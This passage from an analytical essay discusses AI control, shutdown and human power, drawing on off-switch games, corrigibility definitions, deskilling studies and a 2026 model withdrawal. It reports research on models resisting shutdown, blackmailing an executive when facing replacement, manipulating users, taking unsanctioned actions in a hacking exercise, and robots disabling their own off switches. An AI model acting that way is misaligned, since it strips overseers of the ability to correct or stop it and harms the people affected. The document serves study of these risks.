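In the last row, she can't tell the buttons apart, so she tosses a coin and has −1 bit, the same as with the robot that chose her room by coin toss. Heitzig and Potham's model makes her assume the worst about anything the robot has not ruled out, but she would toss a coin even if she assumed an average response, because the buttons would still look the same.

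The labels are only useful to someone who can follow them. If she presses the right button with probability *c*, her power is log₂ (2*c*²), which falls below zero when *c* is less than about 0.71. Below that threshold, the robot would do better to pick a task itself.

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result. They assume one perfectly rational human, who thinks the robot might do anything it has not ruled out, and a robot that always takes the action with the highest score. At the start, the robot can bind itself to any complete plan for the rest of the game, and nobody's goals depend on whether it does. Under these assumptions, the robot can't do better than to commit at once to the plan it would have followed anyway.

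The proof compares two copies of the game. The robot behaves identically in both, but it has committed itself in only one. Any plan the human follows works equally well in either copy. In the copy with the commitment, she knows what the robot will do and can choose the plan that works best given that behavior, so her chance of attaining each goal is at least as high as in the other copy.

This shows that committing to the robot's existing plan can't hurt. Heitzig and Potham also claim that no other commitment would be better, but their own two-button game seems to be a counterexample. If the robot hasn't committed to anything, she tosses a coin, so its best plan is to ignore the buttons and do A, which gives her 0 bits. Committing to that plan still gives her 0 bits, while committing to follow the labels gives her 1. The robot still has a reason to make commitments, but it has to work out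 which one is best.

The robot also has to explain the promise. Heitzig and Potham accept that nobody could understand every detail of a complicated plan. They suggest that a robot with only a few buttons could sort the human's possible goals into groups and label each button with a plan that serves one group well.

### What makes a commitment binding

In these models, a commitment removes actions from those available to the robot. After the human presses the button labelled A, the robot can no longer do B. The models leave out how this happens, and they cannot represent a robot that breaks a commitment.

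Suppose instead that the robot prints the labels but could still do either task. If she believes the labels and the robot honours them, she has 1 bit of conditional power, as before, because she can learn what she needs to know from the labels. But she can't guarantee either task. A commitment that only the AI enforces can make its behaviour easier to predict without reducing what it could do to her.

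The robot in the game would not even have a reason to keep such a promise. Its objective is for her to have power, and before she presses a button, she has more power if the labels are true. Once she has pressed one, the game is about to end, and she has the same power whether the robot does A or B. If the two met every day, breaking a promise could make her trust the labels less tomorrow, so the robot would have some reason to honour them. That reason would disappear if the robot's objective changed or it expected nobody to notice.

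Some promises are easier to make binding than others. In the eight-room example, the AI could promise never to bar rooms 3 and 4, and let a builder take the bars away. Removing the bars would raise the woman's guaranteed power to 2 bits, and she wouldn't have to trust the AI afterwards. A promise to open rooms 5 to 8 is harder to secure, because the AI could break it by doing nothing, and taking away its tools can't prevent that. Someone would have to be able to make the AI act, or the woman would need another way to open the doors.

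A binding commitment can also be bad for people. Heitzig and Potham's robot commits to whatever plan scores best on its measure of human power. If that plan includes disabling the robot's off switch, it would have the same reason to make the plan irrevocable.

### Pause and destroy buttons

Their 2026 paper shows when this would happen. A robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can enable or disable them. There are six possible states. The robot may be destroyed; paused, with only the pause button or both buttons working; or active, with neither button, only the pause button or both working. At each step, the human wants the robot paused with probability *p* and destroys it with probability *q*, if the buttons allow it.

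The human can attain *y* goals with the robot's help but only *x* without it. Each working button adds one goal, because she might want to pause or destroy the robot, but she has nothing left to choose after destroying it. The 2026 paper calls *x* and *y* bits of power, but in its formulas they are effective numbers of goals, as the 2025 version states. So *y* = 100 means 100 goals, or about 6.6 bits.

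The robot tries to keep the discounted sum of 1/(number of goals) low, if the parameters for inequality between people and over time are both 1. Enabling only the pause button is then better than enabling neither if

$$\frac{1-\gamma p}{y+1} + \frac{\gamma p}{x+1} < \frac{1}{y}$$

With *y* = 100, *x* = 90 and γ = 0.99, this holds when *p* is below about 1/11. The button gives her one extra goal while the robot is running (101 instead of 100) and takes away nine while it is paused (91 instead of 100), so the losses outweigh the gains if she pauses it too often. If *x* and *y* really were bits, a gap of ten would mean about a thousand times as many goals with the robot as without it, and the limit on *p* would fall to about 1/1000.

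The robot tolerates the destroy button much less, because she loses its help for good if it is destroyed. The same formulas show what happens as she depends on it more. In the last column, she is assumed to want it paused 0.1% of the time.

| Goals without the robot (100 with it) | Enables the pause button if *p* is below | Also enables the destroy button if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9.2% | 0.08% |
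| 50 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 0.001% |

In the first row, the robot disables a destroy button that she would use once in a thousand steps, even though its help is worth only 0.15 bits. The robot leaves her less able to stop it as her need for it increases.

This happens because *y* includes the robot's own help, so every button press counts as a loss of human power. If the robot instead scored the human's baseline as 90 goals in every state, leaving out its own contribution, it would always enable the pause button, and would enable the destroy button if *q* was below about 1%. It would still be a little reluctant, because destroying it also ends the human's choice of whether to pause or destroy it.

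The model also treats *p* and *q* as fixed numbers, so the human is as likely to destroy a robot that is helping her as one that is harming her. The robot therefore learns nothing about its own behaviour when she presses the button. If it overestimates how much it helps, it will disable the button that someone could have used to correct the mistake.

### When a robot lets someone switch it off

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) take the opposite view of a button press. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is, so it treats her decision to switch it off as evidence. The robot is considering an action whose value to her, *U*, it does not know. It can bypass the switch and act at once, turn itself off (worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

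Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If she knows the value and decides rationally, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will stop the action whenever it is bad. The robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(U)\,U\right] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where π(*U*) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead. Here Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human it is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

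The result can change if she makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4, so the robot still waits. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting only 7.9, so it bypasses the switch. With equal stakes on both sides, a robot that leans towards acting will defer only if she is no more likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

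For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\pi'(U)\right] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π′ measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait, but making it as uncertain as possible would also make it bad at choosing useful actions.

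Deference in this game therefore rests on the robot's beliefs about itself and about her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch if the human is not fully rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot can learn what she wants only from her decision about the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of another source as a separate condition, so a robot with suitable uncertainty and a sensible human could still fail to defer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown.

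*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives the most damaging reply. Suppose programmers have a 10% chance of making a sign error in the robot's reward function, and the error is harmful half of the time. In that 5% of cases, the robot ignores the order to shut down and causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the average is negative whatever she does. The robot's uncertainty doesn't help because it is uncertain about the wrong things.

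Carey then gives her a "hard override" that stops the robot regardless of its calculations. She can now follow a plan worth 0.9 on average, because she gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one. But the average becomes negative again if a faulty robot can take a route where the override doesn't work. Rewarding the robot for shutting down, by an amount equal to what it would lose, isn't reliable either, because it will still avoid the switch if doing so brings even a trivial gain.

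*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to avoid the dependence on uncertainty. It gives the AI utilities that guarantee deference in a version of the game with private information, partly by penalising moves that permanently remove future options. The guarantee holds only if the AI has those utilities, so a programming error like the one Carey describes could still defeat it.

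Other researchers think the danger of resistance is overstated. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying on helps with many single goals, but an AI may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. He also examines the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad compares such an agent with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when told to.

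If he is right, an AI is less likely to resist, and people's average power is higher than a pessimist would expect. Their guaranteed power stays the same, because they still depend on the AI's cooperation. To guarantee more, they would need a control that works even if the AI resists.

### Definitions of human control

Carey and Everitt give definitions that make it easier to see which parts of human control depend on the AI's compliance. They call an AI *obedient* if it shuts down whenever someone tells it to:

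$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$$

*H* = 0 is the instruction to shut down, *S* = 0 means the AI and any other AI systems it has created are off, and π is the AI's policy. The "do" means the condition must hold even if someone gives the instruction in a situation where the human normally wouldn't. *Shutdown instructability* combines obedience with *vigilance* and *caution*.

| Property | What it requires | When it survives the AI's noncompliance |
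|---|---|---|
| Obedience | The AI shuts down when instructed | When the instruction cuts the AI off directly |
| Vigilance | The human asks for shutdown whenever she should expect continuing to be worse | When she can judge this without the AI's help, or always asks |
| Caution | Shutting the AI down does not leave her below a neutral level of wellbeing, on average | When she can manage without it, whatever it has done so far |

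Carey and Everitt include caution because an AI could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The AI that replaced every door handle with its own locks may be obedient, but a sensible woman won't tell it to shut down if that would leave her stuck in the hallway. Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so that AI could pass Turner's test.

All three properties describe what happens under one policy. An AI that is obedient today could adopt a different policy tomorrow and disobey. But the model separates the AI's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, so it can also represent a human who pulls the plug. If pulling the plug works under every policy the AI could adopt, obedience is guaranteed whatever the AI chooses. The plug must also work despite anything the AI does beforehand, such as creating other systems that keep running.

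They contrast this with *shutdown alignment*, which requires an AI to shut down whenever continuing would be worse for the human, whether or not she asks. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates a user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants and then does the opposite of what it was told. The chatbot is shutdown aligned because it stops when it should, but the user has no control over it, and the good result depends on its judgement and goodwill.

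Even shutdown instructability allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an AI that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human might still let it continue, because on balance she is better off.

### Asking a model to accept correction

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, and uses it in training. The 2026 version asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct, retrain or shut it down, even when it disagrees. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to get its way. Anthropic asks Claude to put this commitment above its broader ethical judgement for now, because training is imperfect and could leave a model with bad values that it doesn't recognise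 as bad.

This differs from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, where the robot defers only if it calculates that the human's decision will lead to a better result. Anthropic does not want Claude's acceptance of oversight to depend on such a calculation, or on whether Claude finds the argument for oversight convincing. If the training works, an overconfident model would still let people switch it off, unlike an overconfident robot in the game.

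The constitution doesn't remove the model's discretion, though. It changes which policy the model is likely to follow without changing what the model is able to do. Anthropic exercises part of the discretion in advance, when it decides in training how Claude should respond to a later order. Claude keeps some, because it has to recognise whether an order is genuine and legitimate. Tests of how models respond to shutdown are needed to check whether training has produced the intended behaviour.

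Because Claude is free to refuse, it also decides whether to help. If the AI in the eight rooms followed these rules perfectly, its overseers could always switch it off, but it could still decline to open room 7 if it thought that doing so was wrong. If those overseers are a company rather than the woman herself, she depends on the company to switch the AI off when she needs it off.

### Stops that do not need the AI's consent

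Anthropic can also stop Claude by turning off the computers it runs on. This works whatever Claude thinks of the constitution, as long as no copy is running somewhere else. A circuit breaker, a mechanical lock or a separate control system can similarly limit an AI that runs machinery. An engineer can test such a stop by ordering the AI to keep going and then cutting the power, whereas a test of the AI's willingness to stop shows only what it did on that occasion.

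A hardware stop has to be out of the AI's reach and stop everything that matters. Carey and Everitt note that switching off an AI may achieve nothing if it has handed its work to other systems. A stop can also come too late, since switching off an AI that has already barred rooms 3 and 4 leaves the bars in place.

Other people can provide a stop too. The owner of the building could employ a guard who holds the breaker key and checks what the AI is doing. The woman would then depend on the guard, who might be asleep, afraid of the owner or persuaded by the AI. But the AI could no longer shut her out just by changing its mind, because it would also have to defeat or win over the guard. Adding a second guard helps less than it would if the guards' failures were independent, because an AI that was trying to stay on could use the same lie on both. With independent failures, two guards who each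 fail one time in ten would both fail only one time in a hundred.

Laws work less directly, because fines don't deter an AI. A law can require a company to keep a working way to stop the AI, let inspectors test it, and punish managers who remove it. It can also give people a right to a service, so the company must provide another way into room 7 if the AI refuses. These obligations bind the company even if the AI's policy changes, but a court may take months to enforce them, and they depend on officials who can still act without the AI's help.

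Stopping the AI may also do harm. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that runs an electricity network, where a sudden shutdown could be dangerous. The operators would need a way to hand control back to people, and those people would need to know how to run the network. The woman has the same problem if she has forgotten the way to rooms 1 and 2, because using her switch won't help her find it.

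## What happens when AI is withdrawn or does not comply

People who switch off an AI have to rely on what they can still do themselves. Researchers have tried to measure this, mostly by letting people use an AI system for a while and then testing them without it.

### Doctors who had worked with AI

Much of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. The most important ones to find are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination, and doctors who get used to it might look less carefully when it is off.

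Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that something like this had happened at four Polish centres. They counted only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the patients may have differed between the two periods, and the study had no comparison group of doctors without access to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal and found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way.

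A larger trial in Norway found no such drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors' use of the software. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, which can be determined without a laboratory test.

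| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software and did no worse after losing it than at the start. They don't seem to have learned much from using it. The group's detection rate rose from 31.9% at the start to 36.3% after the software was withdrawn, but the doctors with the highest rates did most of the procedures in that last phase. The group's rate would have risen to about 35.8% even if every doctor had kept their original rate.

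The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other colonoscopies when they did the unaided ones, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may dip while people use AI and recover after they stop. If so, the Polish figure is a better estimate of how doctors would perform in a sudden outage, and the Norwegian figure is a better estimate for the months that follow.

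The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss, though. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The results are also consistent with a true detection rate of about 23% to 31% after the software was removed, and a rate of 23% would mean a drop almost as large as the Polish one. Because every doctor went through the phases in the same order, the trial also can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over time.

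Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that doctors do not lose skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection rates held up over three years after the introduction of AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. That comparison involved only six doctors, so the better ones may have trained with AI by chance.

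### Pupils and programmers who learned with AI

Random assignment gives much stronger evidence that AI caused a difference, because the groups should otherwise be alike on average. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) used it in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised maths with a plain chat version of GPT-4. Others used a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of answers and whose instructions included guidance from teachers. The rest had only their books and notes.

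During practice, pupils with the plain version scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Pupils who had used the plain version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as that group. The harm therefore depended on the AI's design and not just on its use. Pupils who had used the plain version did not realise they had learned less, so asking people whether they depend on AI may not reveal that they do.

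Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, while the others averaged 67%. The assistant had not made its users significantly faster.

These experiments show that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but not that people lose skills they already have, as the woman who forgot the way to rooms 1 and 2 did. The evidence for that kind of loss comes mainly from before-and-after comparisons such as the colonoscopy studies. A better study would randomly assign experienced doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test both groups without it, on the day it is withdrawn and again some months later.

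### The June 2026 withdrawal

A much larger group of people later lost access to an AI with almost no notice. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban covered foreign employees of US companies and cyber defenders working for international partners. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* dates the suspension to the same evening, while Chatham House dates it to the following day. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

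The government acted after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The withdrawal is weaker evidence about dependence than one might expect from that number, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only on 9 June and users had had three days to come to depend on it. The directive also left Anthropic's older models and other companies' models available. A programmer who went back to the model she had used the week before would still have been working with AI, so finishing her project on time wouldn't show that she could have done it without AI.

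Cyber defenders may have lost more, since Mythos 5 was particularly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But if Anthropic was right that other available models could already do the hacking tasks that worried the government, defenders too could have switched to those models. To measure stand-alone power, researchers would have to follow people who lost every AI system at once and record which parts of their work stopped, which slowed down and which they did by hand.

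The episode is better evidence about who controls access, since neither model refused to help anyone. A government and a company cut off the users, who had no say in it, and the government also decided who got access back first. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes how the government let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June while other users waited. Lawfare called the cutoff the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) interpreted it as a warning to people in other countries not to build their future on American AI.

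These users will find it hard to estimate the risk of another withdrawal. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that by October the administration still had not published its framework for advanced models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

The withdrawal also showed that a developer that runs the computers hosting a widely used model can turn it off within about a day. But nothing suggests that the models tried to resist, so the withdrawal did not test whether a shutdown would work against a model that resisted.

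### Models that are told to stop

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports the most discussed tests of whether AI models resist being shut down. Models worked through a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message told the model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

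In an early round of tests, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions didn't tell it to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they did. The later study covered 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Resistance rates depended heavily on the wording and reached 97% in one case. Models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, although developers normally put their most important instructions in the system prompt.

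Researchers disagree about whether the models were trying to stay on or just trying to finish the task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models were trying to finish the task. The models had been asked to complete the problems and also to allow a shutdown that made this impossible. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Schlatter and colleagues then tried clearer instructions and still found some resistance, so ambiguity does not seem to explain every case.

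Thorstad accepts that some leading models may resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks most of the results for 12 of the 13 models can be read as evidence against widespread resistance. He also distinguishes the claim that some models may resist from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. A model's decision to carry on with a maths exercise is weak evidence for the stronger claim, because the model might behave differently if the stakes were clear.

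Artificial tests can also understate how often a model would resist, because it may behave better when it suspects a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 models in a fictional company where some of them learned that they were about to be replaced. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail an executive in 96% of runs. In a variant where Claude Opus 4 first considered whether it was being tested, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was a test.

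The meaning of a 7% rate also depends on whether we want to estimate people's average power or their guaranteed power. For average power, 7% is much better than 79%. Guaranteed power depends on whether the model *can* prevent the shutdown, and a single success shows that it can for that switch. A perfect record of compliance is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might be able to resist but choose not to. However, the switch in these experiments was a script on a computer that the model was operating. The researchers could have ended any run from outside, even when the model prevented the scripted shutdown.

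The models in these tests date from 2025, and companies have since replaced most of them with more capable ones, so the rates may not apply to current systems. More recent models can still go beyond what people allow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, about a fifth, and these actions affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases. The exercise measured the model's hacking skills and did not test whether it would accept being shut down.

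### Control that depends on what models cannot do

If tests of willingness are so hard to interpret, people need some other reason to think they could stop an AI that turned against them. Anthropic gives its reasons in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). On misalignment, it first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent many kinds of harm. In the worst case, where a model is misaligned across the board and nobody knows it, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that it would prevent a catastrophe.

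METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

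The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it asked for no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

In one respect, an AI's limited capabilities are a better basis for control than its good intentions, because they add to the power people have whether or not it cooperates. METR's judgement therefore suggests that people have some control over today's models that they would keep even if the models' behaviour changed.

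Guaranteed power shrinks as models become more capable, which AI companies are working hard to achieve. If one model can't evade its monitors and its successor can, but both behave well, users will notice only that the successor is more useful.

Nobody knows exactly where the present limits are, either. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its argument, that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that these capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, this time with access to extensive non-public data. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Models that speed up AI research could shorten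 the time for which limited capabilities protect people, although the threshold does not measure the ability to evade control.

Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from outside use of its models than from use within the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier pilot study, assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI run outside the company's control. A company that uses such agents to write its monitoring software or check other agents' work depends on their cooperation for some of the safeguards it would need if they stopped cooperating.

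### Keeping the controls but handing over the judgement

People can also lose influence when the AI works, does what they ask and would stop if told to. Suppose the woman can open the door to room 1 herself, but every morning she asks the AI which room she ought to want and goes there. Her keys and the AI's abilities are the same as before. The measures of power in bits may not change, because they count the goals she could attain if she had them, regardless of how she came to have the goal she pursues.

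Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Conversations usually don't reveal a person's values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, for example by looking for users who left moral judgements to Claude or asked it to make value-laden decisions for them.

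One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for harm. Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality was the most common severe problem, at 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

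About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In some of the relationship conversations, users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, and apparently sent what Claude wrote with few or no changes. Some later regretted it, and one summary of their comments includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

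Sharma and colleagues found signs that a distorted belief had led to real actions in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted in a way that did not fit their values in 0.018%. The true rates could be higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. The model's ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the two could still differ a good deal.

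This kind of disempowerment differs from losing skill. Sharma and colleagues don't count someone as disempowered if she forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS, since she can still see the world accurately and act on her values. Her stand-alone power has still fallen, and she will be lost if the GPS fails at sea. A person can also be disempowered in their sense without losing any skill, for example if she could write her own message to a partner but sends one that does not express what she thinks.

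Deferring to an AI that knows more can be sensible, just as it can be sensible for patients to defer to doctors. It becomes a problem for control when the person needs her own judgement to check the AI. Carey and Everitt's vigilant human has to recognise when she should ask for a shutdown. If she asks the AI whether to shut it down and always accepts its answer, the AI in effect decides whether she uses her off switch, even though the switch may work perfectly.

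People may not object to this while it is happening. Sharma and colleagues found that users who rated their conversations gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The share of such conversations among those rated also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. A company that trains its models to earn immediate approval could therefore unintentionally make them better at taking over people's judgement. When the researchers tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score responses for being helpful, honest and harmless, it sometimes gave the higher score to the more disempowering response.

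## Whether power held by permission is really power

The woman in the hallway with eight doors gets into every room she asks for. She has 3 bits of conditional power but only 1 bit of guaranteed power. Someone might object that the AI has never refused her anything, so the lower figure measures a danger and not a lack of power. Political philosophers have argued about this kind of objection for decades, usually using the example of a slave with a kindly master.

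### Freedom as non-domination

The *republican* view of freedom, which dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to any modern party, holds that a person is free if nobody *dominates* her. Philip Pettit has done more than any other living philosopher to revive this view. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defined domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that another person could make.

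A choice here is a set of options. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) describes the options as possibilities that exclude one another and cover every case, where the person's wishes decide which one comes about. Interference includes physically blocking an option, penalising it, threatening a penalty, and deceiving someone about what an option is worth (Lovett and Pettit 2019, *Preserving Republican Freedom*). Interference is arbitrary if the interferer can do it at will, without having to respect the other person's interests as that person sees them.

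Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) gives an example that shows why control matters. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it no sooner than 24 hours after he asks. When the friend makes him wait, the friend is following terms the man set himself. If the friend kept the key without this agreement, even out of concern for the man's health, the friend would dominate him.

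The standard example of domination without interference is a slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he likes. Similarly, a rider can let a horse go where it pleases while still holding the reins. Pettit also imagines a row of open doors with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will, and the woman is in almost exactly that situation.

Pettit argues that a master's capacity to interfere matters even when it is unused, because everything the slave does depends on the master's continuing goodwill. The slave of a kind master is better off than the slave of a cruel one, but both act only with permission. Pettit also argues that if freedom required only that nobody interferes, a slave could become free by flattering his master. He thinks this is absurd, and that nobody can become free "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". He proposes an *eyeball test*, which people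 pass if they can look each other in the eye without having reason for fear or deference.

This theory fits some of the woman's doors better than others. She can open rooms 3 and 4 herself, so an AI that can bar them can interfere in a choice she already has. Rooms 5 to 8 are harder to classify. An AI that leaves them shut only withholds help, which we don't usually call interference. But the owner of a village's only well has great power over the neighbours just by being free to refuse them water. The more the woman needs what is in room 5, the more natural it is to say that the AI dominates her by holding the key.

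Domination also requires an agent. A robot with a flat battery leaves the woman stuck in the hallway but doesn't dominate her. According to Simpson, Pettit counts something as an agent if one can talk to it and engage with it to mutual benefit, which requires it to have reasonably consistent attitudes. People can disagree about whether an AI system passes that test, but the company that runs it clearly does. The users who lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 depended on the will of Anthropic and the US government, whether or not the models themselves are agents.

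### Sparrow's argument against a friendly superintelligence

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's theory to AI in 2023. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had said that superintelligent machines might keep us as pets if we were lucky, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, later welcomed the idea. Sparrow argues that this would be a bad outcome however well the machines treated us. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his reasoning step by step, and in slightly condensed form it goes like this:

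1. We should want to be free.
2. Anyone who wants to be free should want nothing to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A superintelligent AI could do so even if it were friendly.
5. So we should not want even a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

Steps 2 and 3 come from Pettit's theory, so the new claim is step 4. People who worry about superintelligence mostly accept that it could defeat human attempts to limit its power, which is why they want it to be friendly. But friendliness wouldn't remove the domination, because domination depends on what an AI could do rather than what it chooses to do.

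Sparrow thinks an AI that interfered only for our own good would still dominate us, because even a benevolent dictator dominates people. Pettit similarly argues that a paternalist who acts on their idea of your interests, and treats your own idea of them as inferior, is imposing their will on you even if their idea is better.

Sparrow then considers an AI that asks people what they want, listens to them and helps them get it. He compares it to a powerful government, under which citizens can be free only if the government has to justify itself to them and they can stop it when it fails to convince them, if necessary by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. The AI that opens every door on request has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it takes the woman's orders only while it is willing to.

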